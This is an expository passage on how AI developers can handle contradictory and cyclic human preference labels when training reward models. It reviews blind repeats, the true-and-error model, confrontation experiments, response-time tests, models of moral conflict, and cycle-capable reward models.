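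The team compared several ways to filter the data in the first round. Filtering by agreement among language models alone improved the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by human annotators improved it by 2.3 points. The researchers suggest that the limited quality of the AI judges may explain the difference.

The strongest evidence that contradictions are mistakes comes from the pairs the team had discarded. When the team reversed the labels on these pairs and added them to the 26 million, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, and accuracy at picking the most harmless of several replies rose from 82.8% to 86.6%. Reversing mostly random labels would only have added more random labels, so a large share of the discarded labels must have been wrong by the benchmarks' standard.

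However, that standard is agreement with the benchmark answers, and the gain is an average over millions of pairs. Some of the reversed labels may have come from raters who understood the question and held a minority view. A reward model that learned the majority's preferences would predict these raters' labels wrongly, so filtering would discard the labels and reversal would record the opposite of what the raters chose. The benchmark score would go up in either case. The team had language models rate how controversial each pair was, but used the ratings to diversify the data and guide annotators. A developer could also use such ratings to exempt controversial pairs from reversal, and keep the original label next to each reversed one so that others can check the change.

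## Asking raters again about contradictory comparisons

Averaging, cycle removal and relabeling all change labels without consulting the raters. A developer who can still reach the raters can ask them again and use the new answers to outvote or replace the old ones. Asking again can also test why the labels contradicted each other. In a blind repeat, the rater gets an old comparison with no sign that she has answered it before, and the share of answers she changes measures how often she errs. In a confrontation, she sees her contradictory answers side by side and chooses whether to change any of them, which shows whether she regards the contradiction as a mistake.

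### What blind repeats measure

Suppose a rater has a settled view on each pair but gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. Two of her answers to the same pair differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability

e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

If a rater changes 18% of her answers on the repeat, her error rate is 10%. For any reversal rate r, the error rate is (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2, assuming that she is right more often than wrong. On the disputed kidney pairs, where two answers from one person conflicted about one time in five, it would be about 11%. The estimate needs a fair number of repeats, because a rater who changes 18 answers out of 100 could plausibly have an error rate from about 6% to 15%.

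The reversal rate also predicts how many cycles to expect. A rater with a fixed order who errs with probability e on every pair gives cyclic answers on e(1 − e) of triples, which is half her reversal rate. If a developer finds reversals on 18% of repeats, ordinary error is enough to explain cycles in 9% of triples, but not in 15%. That reversal rate implies a 10% error rate, at which a rater whose real view is a cycle gives cyclic answers 73% of the time, so real cycles on about 9% of triples would account for the excess. This calculation overstates the number of real cycles if raters err most when comparing a triple's top and bottom options, though these are normally the easiest to tell apart.

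Blind repeats can separate some of the explanations for the cycle in the tax example, where ten raters' majorities contradicted one another. If the raters belong to three consistent camps, they will repeat their answers, apart from slips. If each rater is ambivalent and switches among the three camps' rankings from question to question, in the proportions 4, 3 and 3, she will reverse 42% of her answers on two of the pairs and 48% on the third. An indifferent rater who answers at random will reverse 50%. Ten raters who repeat all three comparisons are therefore enough to distinguish camps from ambivalence, but far too few to distinguish ambivalence from indifference.

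The timing of the repeat matters too. An ambivalent rater may give most weight to honesty one day and to friendship the next, which would reverse her answers. A developer who asks her twice in one sitting would get the same answers both times and wrongly conclude that she has a settled view.

### The true-and-error model

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum's true-and-error model separates changes of view from errors. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) applies it to individuals' choices between gambles. The model assumes that a rater's true preferences stay the same during a short session, so it attributes any reversal within the session to error. Her true preferences may change between sessions, and they may be cyclic.

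The model can also describe a group of raters who each answer the same pair twice. Let p be the share who truly prefer X to Y. The four possible results have these probabilities:

- X both times: p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- X, then Y: e(1 − e)
- Y, then X: e(1 − e)
- Y both times: pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

Suppose that, of 100 raters, 57 choose X both times, 25 choose Y both times and 18 switch. These counts fit an error rate of 10% and a true preference for X among 70% of raters. In each round, 66 raters choose X. If every rater had a 66% chance of choosing X each time, about 45 would switch. Only 18 do, so most of the variation comes from differences between raters.

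Three comparisons have eight possible patterns of answers, two of them cyclic, so two rounds have 64 possible combinations. The model predicts how often each combination occurs from an error rate for each pair and a share for each of the eight true patterns. A rater may give the same cycle twice because it is her true view and she makes no errors, or because her true view is an order and she makes the same error twice. If she errs 10% of the time, the probability of giving the cycle twice is 0.9⁶, or 53%, when it is her true view, and 0.9⁴ × 0.1², or 0.7%, when her true view is an order that differs from the cycle in one answer.

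A repeated cycle is therefore much stronger evidence of a true cycle than a single cyclic answer. If 2% of triples are truly cyclic and the error rate is 10%, a rater who gives a cyclic answer once has a 14% chance of truly holding that cycle. If she gives the same cycle twice, the chance is 62%, and if she gives it three times, it is 94%.

To test a rater for real cycles, Birnbaum finds the shares and error rates that best fit the 64 counts, then fits the model again with both cyclic shares fixed at zero. If the second fit is significantly worse, he concludes that the rater's true preferences were cyclic at least part of the time.

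He argues that tests using only the share of choices on each pair can't settle the question. In one of his examples, the choice shares match the second professor's. No mixture of rankings can produce them, but a person with a single ranking can, if she errs on 10% of choices between neighbouring options and 30% of choices between the top and bottom ones. In another example, a person's true preferences follow one cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time and a transitive order the rest of the time. Her choice shares pass both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture test, even though her true preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

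### Birnbaum's results with gambles

Birnbaum tested the model on 24 students, who chose between gambles with three equally likely prizes. One triple was X = ($15, $15, $3), Y = ($10, $10, $10) and Z = ($27, $5, $5). When the gambles are played separately, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more therefore forms a cycle without making a mistake.

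The students judged four such triples. In each of 30 sessions, every pair appeared twice, with the positions of the gambles swapped. Birnbaum excluded two students who answered almost at random. Among the other 22, the median student gave the same answer to both presentations of a pair 90% of the time.

Seven of the 22 students had significantly intransitive preferences at least part of the time, and their estimated shares of cyclic preferences ranged from 8% to 95%. Fourteen students showed signs that their true preferences had changed over the 30 sessions. For 21 of the 22, reversals were more common between sessions further apart, as one would expect if preferences drift. This pattern is hard to reconcile with models in which a person draws a new ranking at random for every choice.

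One student began with a mixture of patterns but gave the same cycle every time in the last eight sessions. Asking again made this student's cyclic answers more consistent rather than correcting them. The student's overall choice shares still passed the mixture test on all four triples, so a researcher who looked only at those shares could have described the preferences as transitive.

These results are weak evidence about how often moral judgments are cyclic. Birnbaum chose triples that had produced many cycles in an earlier experiment by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna, and his model did not fit the answers of three of the 22 students well. Cycle rates also varied greatly between groups of people. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) estimated that 51% of the earlier experiment's 100 participants truly had one particular cycle on the gambles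 above, though the model fitted that triple poorly. The estimate for the students was 2%. The earlier participants had ranked the three gambles between their two rounds of choices, which Birnbaum notes may have affected their preferences. A developer who wants a clean repeat should avoid asking for a ranking between rounds.

A blind repeat measures how reliably a rater reports her view, not whether the view is sensible. Two of the students gave the same answer to both presentations 99% of the time, but in the pairs that Birnbaum had included to check attention, they always chose the gamble that never paid more than the other and often paid less.

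### The danger of asking until the answers agree

If a developer sends back only the cyclic triples, replaces the answers, and repeats this until no cycles remain, the labels will be coherent even if the rater has no view. If a rater flips a coin for each answer, 25% of her triples are cyclic. When the developer asks again about those triples, a quarter of them will be cyclic again, leaving 6.25% of the total. After another round, only 1.6% are still cyclic.

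The table compares this rater with two others who err on 10% of answers, one with a fixed order and one whose true view is a cycle on every triple. The last column gives the share of cyclic triples if the developer asks about every triple three times and takes the majority answer on each pair.

| Rater | Cyclic at first | Cycles re-asked once | Cycles re-asked twice | All asked three times, majority kept |
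|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 9% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Coin flips | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 25% |
| True cycle | 73% | 53% | 39% | 92% |

Asking again only about cycles lowers the cycle rate for all three raters, so a lower rate is no evidence that the labels have improved. For the rater with a true cycle, it also replaces accurate reports of her view with mistakes. Asking about every triple the same number of times and taking the majority answers lowers the cycle rate for the rater with an order, leaves it unchanged for the coin-flipper, and raises it for the rater with a true cycle.

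Repeating only the contradictory comparisons can also make a useless intervention look effective. Suppose the developer writes clearer instructions, sends them out with the cyclic triples, and finds that 91% of the cycles have disappeared. A rater who has a fixed ranking and errs on 10% of comparisons would produce the same result even if the new instructions had no effect.

A random control sample prevents this mistake. If the developer also asks the coin-flipping rater again about triples that were coherent the first time, a quarter of those will now be cyclic. Out of 1,000 triples, about 188 will become cyclic and another 188 will stop being cyclic, so the total will still be about 250.

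### A protocol

A developer can build these precautions into the procedure from the start:

1. Flag every cycle, every reversed answer and every conflict between a comparison and a separate verdict. Add at least as many comparisons at random from the rest.
2. Send each comparison back to the rater who first judged it. A new rater's answer measures disagreement between people, and doesn't show whether the original rater slipped.
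3. Repeat the comparisons blind, with the options in swapped positions and unrelated pairs in between. Ask once in the same session and once on a later day.
4. Only then show each rater her contradictory answers, mixed with some sets of answers that were consistent. Let her change any answer or none, and ask for a short reason.
5. Stop after the planned number of rounds, even if contradictions remain.
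6. Keep every answer, with its date, the positions of the options, the response time and the stage at which the rater gave it.

The blind repeats have to come before the confrontation, because once a rater has seen her own cycle, she may remember it and answer later questions to avoid another. The random comparisons also keep her from guessing that a question comes back only when her first answer was wrong.

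If a cycle exists only in the majority votes, there may be no individual contradiction to show anyone. In the three-camp version of the tax example, all ten raters could repeat every answer, review their labels and find nothing to change. The developer would then have good evidence that the raters really disagree, and she would have to decide whose standard to follow, because asking them again would not settle it.

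The protocol needs some changes for AI raters. When a developer can read a model's probability for each answer, as Wasson and colleagues could, repeating the identical question gives no new information, but swapping the positions of the options or rewording the question does, since position alone changed many of the models' rankings in their study.

### Showing people their own contradictions

The most detailed confrontation experiments come from economics. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, define a mistake as a rule violation that the person would not maintain after understanding what the rule and her choices imply. By this definition, the rater herself decides whether a contradiction is a mistake.

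In their laboratory experiment, people first decided whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them. For example, someone who adopted transitivity and later chose lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C if the experimenters picked that rule for payment. People then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, the experimenters showed them any conflicts between their rules and their choices, and they could change the choices, give up the rule, do some of both or leave the conflict as it was.

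The experiment covered transitivity and five other rules, including the rule that a person who once chooses one lottery over another should always do so. On average, about 85% of people adopted a rule, but those who did broke it about as often as those who didn't. When people saw the conflict, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

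The 47% figure supports the view that contradictions are mistakes, since these people corrected their choices by a standard they had adopted themselves. The other results show a drawback of automatic repair, because a program that forced every choice to fit the rules would have overridden people who had seen the conflict and had not agreed to change their choices. The figures combine all six rules, so they don't give the share of cycles that people would correct.

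Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar procedure with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers showed the students which of their choices were inconsistent and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices were more consistent with almost all the rules the study tested. Benjamin and colleagues regard the "untutored" first choices as possible mistakes and the reconsidered ones as a better measure of what people want. But greater consistency alone doesn't show that they are right, because students who only wanted to please the researchers would also have become more consistent.

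### Pressure to agree

Confronting people with their contradictions can push them towards the answer they think the experimenter wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), both main methods for showing people their violations involve some sort of "education" or "preaching".

Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to measure this pressure by also offering people the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. People adopted these deliberately unappealing rules only about 10% of the time, so they were not accepting every rule they were offered. When a conflict appeared, they were also much more likely to give up the opposite rules than the real ones. This is good evidence that people found transitivity and the other rules appealing. It is less clear whether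 it rules out pressure at the last stage, where a person who sees a conflict on the screen may infer that she ought to resolve it.

Paid raters may feel more pressure, because they may worry about losing work if they contradict themselves. Cycles make it particularly easy to comply, because a rater can remove one by reversing any of the three labels, without thinking about the moral question again. Blind repeats can help check for this. If she changes the same label that she had already reversed on a blind repeat, the original label was probably a slip. If she picks a label at random, it will match the one she reversed on the repeat only about a third of the time.

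As another check, raters can be shown some of their consistent answers in the same way. If they change nearly as many of these as of the contradictory ones, most of the revisions come from being asked to reconsider. The wording of the request probably matters too. Participants in the larger kidney study rarely changed a choice when they had to confirm it, but the request did not point out any contradiction.

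### Judging two dilemmas together

Confronting raters with their contradictory moral judgments raises a further problem, because seeing two cases together can change the principle a person applies. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) studied this in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, using the trolley and footbridge problems. In the trolley problem, someone can divert a runaway trolley away from several people and onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge problem, someone can save the same number by pushing one person into the trolley's path. Most people who consider the cases separately approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the person, though the same number die in each.

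People who considered both problems together tended to judge them alike. Some accepted action in both cases because it saves more lives, while others rejected it in both. Barak-Corren and colleagues therefore warn that judging cases together may polarize moral judgment. A developer who showed raters such a pair together would get more consistent answers from each rater but possibly more disagreement among raters.

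The original pair of answers was also not clearly a mistake. Many people, including philosophers, think it matters whether a death is a means to an end or a side effect, and someone who holds this view can give different answers to the two dilemmas without contradiction. If she drops the distinction when she sees the cases together, her revised answers are consistent whether she noticed that it was never important to her or the joint presentation drew her attention to the numbers and away from the manner of the killing.

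In later experiments, people made to choose between two harmful actions preferred the one that saved more lives, even though they found it more aversive. This resembles the reversals that Landy and colleagues found between ratings and comparisons. Confronting raters with two of their separate verdicts also asks them to compare, so it tends to favour whatever considerations stand out in comparisons. A developer should therefore record a revised answer as an answer to a different question, rather than as a correction of the original.

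### Using response times

Response times can give evidence about a contradiction without confronting the rater with it. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, rely on two regularities from psychology. People make easy choices faster than hard ones, and with fewer errors. Errors should therefore tend to be slow, so a cycle that a person repeatedly forms quickly is hard to attribute to error.

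Their test takes many answers to the same pair from one person. Let G(x,t) be the share of all the person's answers on a pair that were for x and took no longer than t seconds, and G(y,t) the same share for y. The data reveal a preference for x if

G(x,t) ≥ G(y,t) for every t.

The condition is that, for any deadline, at least as many of the choices made before it were for x as for y. The researchers prove that, if stronger preferences produce faster choices, this is enough to identify the direction of the underlying preference, however the random errors are distributed. If the condition holds for all three pairs in a cycle, and strictly for at least one, no combination of transitive preferences and random error can explain the data.

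The method can separate a real cycle from a changing ranking. The first professor chose each meeting place over the next in two thirds of cases, although her ranking was transitive every time. If each ranking comes from scores, the score differences around the loop add up to zero each time. Their averages therefore also add up to zero, so at least one average must be zero or go against her usual choice. On that pair, she must have felt her rarer choices more strongly on average and made them faster, so the condition fails.

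Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two older sets of lottery choices. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the other, 30 people made 200 each. Among loops of three or more lotteries, the choices revealed a preference on every pair in 21% of loops in the larger set and 54% in the smaller. Averaged over people, 19% of these loops in the larger set and 14% in the smaller had truly nontransitive preferences.

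Those percentages don't measure how many contradictions are real, because most of the loops in the calculation contained no contradiction. Among the observed violations of weak stochastic transitivity, the test identified 19% in the larger set and 40% in the smaller as real. The rest could be noise or real cycles, so these figures are lower limits. In the most common real cycles, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up the better chance for a much larger prize, which brought them back to the start. Raters could conceivably do the same with a series of AI replies, each slightly less cautious and slightly more useful than the last.

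Moral choices show at least one of the regularities that the method needs. In the kidney study, participants took longer when they went against their usual choice, as expected if errors are slow. But AI replies vary in length, so response times would partly measure reading time. The method also needs many repetitions, and participants in the two lottery studies judged each pair 20 to 48 times. A developer could use it on a small calibration set, though raters who see the same moral dilemma 20 times may remember their earlier answers.

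The test doesn't identify ambivalence either. A rater who feels strong considerations on both sides is likely to choose slowly and inconsistently, but so is one who can hardly tell the options apart. In both cases the condition would often fail, and the result would be inconclusive. The true-and-error model has a similar limitation, since it treats wavering within a session as error.

### Choosing which questions to ask next

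Repeat questions are expensive, so a developer may want to use active learning, which picks the comparison whose answer is likely to be most informative given the answers so far. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, point out that active learning methods usually assume stable preferences, little noise and a correct model of how the person decides. Each of these assumptions can fail when people judge moral questions.

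They tested the consequences on simulated raters who compared cases with 3 to 15 features, such as a patient's age or number of dependents. Most of the raters gave each feature a weight and chose the case with the higher weighted total. The researchers compared two algorithms for choosing questions against random questions. One picked pairs near the boundary where the learned model would switch its choice. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the pair whose answer would most reduce its uncertainty about the rater's preferences.

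The results depended on the source of the inconsistency. When the simulated raters had fixed weights and random noise affected only their final answers, the Bayesian method beat random questions even at high noise levels. When the weights themselves varied from question to question, both algorithms did about as well as random questions at almost every noise level. A developer who assumes that contradictions are slips may therefore gain nothing from an elaborate method of choosing questions if the raters are shifting between moral priorities.

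Lasting changes of view caused more trouble. In some simulations, the rater's weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and eventually did better than random questions. With ten features and a late change, both algorithms did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their questions using answers that no longer applied. The gains from active learning also shrank or vanished when the algorithm's model of the rater was badly wrong, for example when she cared about features missing from the model.

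Keswani and colleagues conclude that active learning can still help if the changes and the noise are small. Their simulations did not include cycles, but the results are relevant to choosing which comparisons to repeat. An algorithm that selects the most informative pairs tends to pick close calls, and people's answers on the kidney pairs were least stable when the two patients' scores were close. If a developer repeats only those pairs, she will overestimate how often her raters contradict themselves across the whole dataset. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate and a baseline for checking whether the algorithm's questions are worth the extra effort.

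## The view that contradictions record moral conflict

When a developer asks again, some raters give the same contradictory answers, and others review their contradictions but decline to change them. Defenders of the third view expect this because they think people judge right and wrong by several standards at once, such as honesty, loyalty and respect for other people's decisions, with no fixed way to weigh one against another. A forced choice hides any conflict between these standards. If a rater resolves the conflict differently the next time, the contradiction is the only sign of it, and repairing the contradiction removes that sign.

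Defenders of this view need to show that a careful person with stable values can produce a cycle, but the view doesn't imply that every contradiction records a moral conflict.

### How a consistent person can produce a cycle

In the tax example, each of three camps of raters ranked replies X, Y and Z by a different concern, but one person can have all three concerns. By honesty, the order is X, Y, Z; by reluctance to decide for others, it is Z, X, Y; and by friendship, it is Y, Z, X. Suppose she cares about the three equally and, given two replies, picks the one that ranks higher on more of them.

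| Comparison | Honesty | Reluctance to decide for others | Friendship | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | X | X | Y | X |
| Y or Z | Y | Z | Y | Y |
| Z or X | X | Z | Z | Z |

Her answers form a cycle every time, with no slips and no change of mind. A blind repeat would return the same three labels.

The mathematician Kenneth May reported an experiment with this structure in 1954. He asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The partners were described so that ranking them by intelligence, looks or wealth produced a different one of these orders. Seventeen students gave the cycle that comes from always choosing the partner who is better on two of the three qualities. If all 62 had chosen at random, about eight would have given that cycle. Most of the students did not form a cycle.

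The psychologist Amos Tversky described another route to a cycle in 1969. A person compares two options on the attribute she cares about most, but if the difference is small, she ignores it and moves on to the next attribute. Suppose a rater cares most about honesty, but picks the kinder reply when two replies differ by only one point in honesty. Reply A scores 6 for honesty and 1 for kindness, B scores 5 and 2, and C scores 4 and 3. She picks B over A and C over B for kindness, but A over C for honesty. Tversky found cycles of this kind in choices between gambles, though he had selected participants who showed signs of them in an earlier session.

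Someone who regards cycles as mistakes can answer that both rules discard information. The first ignores how strongly each concern favors a reply, and the second ignores small differences that add up to a large one. If the rater instead gave each reply a total score across all her concerns, her judgments could never form a cycle, because the totals would put the replies in a single order. But adding up the concerns requires a common unit for honesty, friendship and restraint, and she may not have one. The dispute then depends on whether some options are incomparable, which philosophers have debated at length.

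### Conflict and indifference

Flanigan and Si give this view a mathematical form. In their model, a person has several priorities, and each priority is a complete, transitive ranking of the policies that an automated system could follow. Each priority j has a weight ωⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. When someone asks her to choose between outcomes y and y′ in a single case, let Δⱼ be the amount by which priority j favors y. For priorities that judge every case separately, the evidence on each side is

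s⁺ = Σⱼ ωⱼ max(Δⱼ, 0) and s⁻ = Σⱼ ωⱼ max(−Δⱼ, 0).

The person's state depends on the total r = s⁺ + s⁻ and the balance κ = s⁺ − s⁻. She is indifferent if the total is below a threshold τᵣ. She is in conflict if the total reaches τᵣ but the size of the balance, |κ|, is less than a set fraction τκ of the total. Otherwise she has a definite preference.

Suppose honesty and friendship each have a weight of 0.5 and both thresholds are 0.25. In one comparison, honesty favors the first reply by 0.8 and friendship favors the second by 0.7, so the evidence is 0.40 against 0.35. The total is 0.75 and the balance is only 0.05, so she is in conflict. In another comparison, honesty favors the first reply by 0.1 and friendship favors neither. The total and the balance are both 0.05, so she is indifferent. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the balance, so it gives the first reply the same chance of winning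 in both cases, about 62% at the noise level Flanigan and Si use in their simulations.

Their proof that Bradley-Terry is a special case of the model requires two conditions. The evaluation of a case under each priority must not depend on what the policy does in other cases, and both thresholds must be zero, which rules out indifference and conflict.

The proof also limits what conflict can explain. If a rater's priorities and weights are fixed and she always leans towards the side with more evidence, the balance of evidence between two options is the difference between their total scores. Her true leanings are then transitive, however hard she finds the choices, and any cycle comes from noise. Conflict can produce a systematic cycle only if she does something other than weigh the evidence when she feels torn, such as counting concerns or deciding by just one of them.

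### Values that no single comparison reveals

The other condition fails for some common moral concerns because they apply to a policy as a whole. Flanigan and Si discuss three: that nobody should end up with too little, that each group should get its proper share, and that a policy should treat like cases alike.

They illustrate the first with two people, a and b, and two separate decisions about who gets a good, which allow four possible policies. An egalitarian gives a value of 1 to the two policies that give each person one good, and 0 to the two that give both goods to the same person. Her view of who should get the first good depends on who will get the second. She favors a by 1 if b will get the second good, and b by 1 if a will. If she doesn't know who will get it, the evidence cancels out.

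Suppose this person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and her family's interests a weight of 0.1, and a is her relative. Only the family priority affects her answers to single comparisons, so she leans towards a both times. A developer who fits scores to her labels will conclude that a should always get the good. By her own weights, always giving it to a is worth 0.10, while helping each person once is worth 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of further comparisons would reveal the weight she gives equality.

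Other concerns affect the labels in a misleading way. Someone who thinks a should receive 55% of the goods and b 45% will slightly favor a in each decision, because leaving a with nothing would be a little worse than leaving b with nothing. A model that fits these labels perfectly would give everything to a, although that person would much prefer an even split. Flanigan and Si note that such priorities can also produce cycles. In these cases the labels contradict each other because the question leaves out information that the rater's values depend on, so asking again or adding raters won't help.

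A similar problem arises in AI training. A person may want an assistant to respond to jokes about two religions in the same way, but she can't express this by comparing two replies to a prompt about only one of them. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities first and interpreting their labels based on those priorities, though they leave the details to future work.

### Letting raters say they are undecided

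The simplest way to record a conflict is to let the rater report it. In the tax example, an "undecided" option would help to show whether the majority cycle comes from three consistent camps or from ambivalent raters, since ambivalent raters would choose that option often and members of the camps rarely would.

Some evidence suggests that people would use such an option. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people talked through three kidney-allocation choices each. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or hedging, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices. One participant, choosing between a patient with a dependent and 10 more years to live and a patient with no dependents and 20 more years, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." People also hedge when they are being polite or thinking aloud, so these counts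 may overstate real indecision.

In 2021, Duncan McElfresh and colleagues gave people who were comparing kidney patients the option not to decide. According to Flanigan and Si, participants often took it. McElfresh and colleagues also proposed several models of indecision, some based on the gap in value between the options and others on how desirable the options are in themselves. Flanigan and Si's definition of conflict uses both, requiring strong evidence on each side and a small gap between them.

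Statisticians have had models for "equal" answers since the 1960s. Roger Davidson's model, from 1970, adds a third outcome to Bradley-Terry:

P(tie) = ν√(e^(sᵢ)e^(sⱼ)) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ) + ν√(e^(sᵢ)e^(sⱼ))).

The two options split the remaining probability in the usual Bradley-Terry ratio. The parameter ν controls how common ties are, and ν = 0 gives the original model. If ν = 1, two options with equal scores tie a third of the time, and options with a gap of 2 tie 24% of the time. In P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper's 1967 model, an option must instead clear a threshold to win. Option i beats j with probability e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + θe^(sⱼ)), where θ is at least 1, and the remaining probability goes to a tie.

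In both models, ties are most likely when the two options have equal scores, whatever the reason. A choice between two typing errors can therefore have the same chance of a tie as a choice between betraying a friend and deceiving the public. Each option still has a single score, so neither model can represent a cycle. A developer who wants to know about conflict needs separate buttons for "equal" and "I can't decide".

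### What a forced choice costs

Flanigan and Si used a simulation to estimate how much is lost when people are forced to answer. Each simulated person chose between candidates described by five features, while a learning program picked the questions and estimated the weight the person gave to each feature. The program was designed for answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model, but a person who was indifferent or in conflict used one of three shortcuts instead. They measured how much value the learned policy lost by the person's own standards, as a share of the range available.

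| Shortcut when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important priority that favors one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so a developer who cares only about typical cases could accept forced choices. But the worst-case losses are much larger, and the estimated weights were unreliable. When people fell back on their most important priority, the program overestimated that priority's weight in 38 of 40 runs. Anyone who treated the weights as a description of a person's morality would think her more single-minded than she was.

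In a second simulation, people could report that they were undecided. Flanigan and Si measured the total error in the five weights, which can be at most 2. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 when the program used the undecided answers, 0.16 when people always chose and their choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and 0.34 when the program discarded the undecided answers. An undecided answer shows that the evidence is weak or nearly balanced, which rules out many possible weights. Discarding these answers produced a larger error than forcing a choice because the remaining answers were a biased sample.

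Separate reports of conflict and indifference were barely more useful to the program than a single "undecided" answer. The distinction matters more to a developer who has to decide what the AI system should do when people are conflicted or indifferent. The simulated people reported their states accurately, apart from some noise, whereas real raters might choose "undecided" to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The gains could also be smaller if the questions were chosen at random.

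### Reward models that can represent a cycle

A developer who already has forced-choice labels can keep the cycles by using a more flexible reward model. Zhang and colleagues developed one called the General Preference Model, which gives each reply a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, reply i has two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and its score against reply j is

s(i,j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ.

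The probability that i wins is 1/(1 + e^(−s(i,j))). Swapping the replies reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the order of the replies does not affect the prediction. If bᵢ is 1 for every reply, the score becomes aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

We can picture the two numbers as a point on a circle of radius 1. The score of i against j is then the sine of the anticlockwise angle from i to j, so each reply beats those less than half a circle ahead of it. Three replies spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle, in which each beats the next with a score of 0.87, or a probability of 70%.

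Uneven spacing makes some preferences in the cycle stronger than others. If X is at 0 degrees, Y at 104 and Z at 208, and the model multiplies every score by 0.87, X beats Y 70% of the time, Y beats Z 70% and Z beats X 60%. These percentages match the raters' choices in the tax example. The model computes the multiplier from the prompt, so it can learn strong cycles for some questions and almost none for others.

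Two numbers are not always enough. Suppose a fourth reply beats X, Y and Z. All three would have to lie within the half circle ahead of it, but three points that form a cycle never fit in a half circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that longer lists solve this for some cycles, but that no fixed length is enough for every cycle. It therefore proposes a hybrid with two separate parts:

s(i,j) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + vᵢᵀWvⱼ.

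Here r is an ordinary score, v is the list of numbers from the General Preference Model, and W is the fixed table that makes the second part skew-symmetric. If the fourth reply has a high enough r, it can beat the other three without disturbing their cycle. HodgeRank splits a table of win rates in a similar way, but the hybrid learns both parts from text and can apply them to new replies.

The second part is purely cyclic only if the lists of numbers average to zero across replies. In one trained model the averages were 0.13 and −0.51, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* acknowledges that the cyclic part may therefore contain some of the ranking. In the tax example, the uneven angles also combine X's small overall lead with the cycle, so the size of the learned cyclic part is not a reliable measure of moral conflict.

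### Are majority cycles inevitable?

Such models would hardly be worth the trouble if cycles were very rare. The theorem in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, that they become nearly certain as replies multiply, puts a lower limit on their probability. With n replies and at least three raters,

P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Each rater has a strict ranking, so no individual ever forms a cycle. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In the general version, each reply has a positive weight, and a rater builds her ranking from the top by picking each next reply with a probability proportional to its weight.

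Cycles become very likely as the number of replies grows. Suppose there are three raters, each equally likely to rank the replies in any order. If the replies are divided into separate groups of three, a rater's ranking of one group is independent of her ranking of another, so each group is a new chance for a cycle. That chance is 1 in 18 per group. With 53 groups, or 159 replies, the chance of at least one cycle is over 95%. Fewer replies are needed to reach 95% in practice, because cycles can also form across groups.

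The general version assumes that the weights stay between two fixed limits as the number of replies grows. If the upper limit is ten times the lower one, a rater can prefer one reply to another at most 91% of the time. Raters would probably agree more often than that when comparing a refusal with a working recipe for a poison. When there are many replies, the assumption also forces many of them to have nearly equal weights, and nearly equal replies are the most likely to form cycles.

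Adding raters also makes cycles rarer, unless all rankings are equally likely. If three replies have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the chance of a majority cycle is about 2.5% with three raters and below 0.1% with 101.

The theorem is weak support for the view that cycles record moral conflict, because its cycles come from chance. Another result in the same work is more relevant to lasting disagreement. Of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three replies, about 6% produced a majority cycle. Adding raters would not remove such a cycle, but the 6% figure assumes that every division is equally likely, and nobody has reason to think that moral opinion is spread in this way.

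### Training without scores

Developers can also train an AI system on win rates directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method of this kind called Nash learning from human feedback. It treats training as a game between two versions of the system. Each produces a mixture of replies, and training rewards each version when raters would prefer its replies to the other's. Formally, the method looks for the mixture π that solves

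max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

At the solution, a Nash equilibrium, no other mixture wins more than half the time against it.

In the tax example, the solution is to give reply X 40% of the time, Y 20% and Z 40%. An opponent who always gave X would beat Y 70% of the time and Z 40% of the time, and would win exactly half the time against this mixture. The same holds for an opponent who always gave Y or Z. A system that fully maximized Bradley-Terry scores would always give X.

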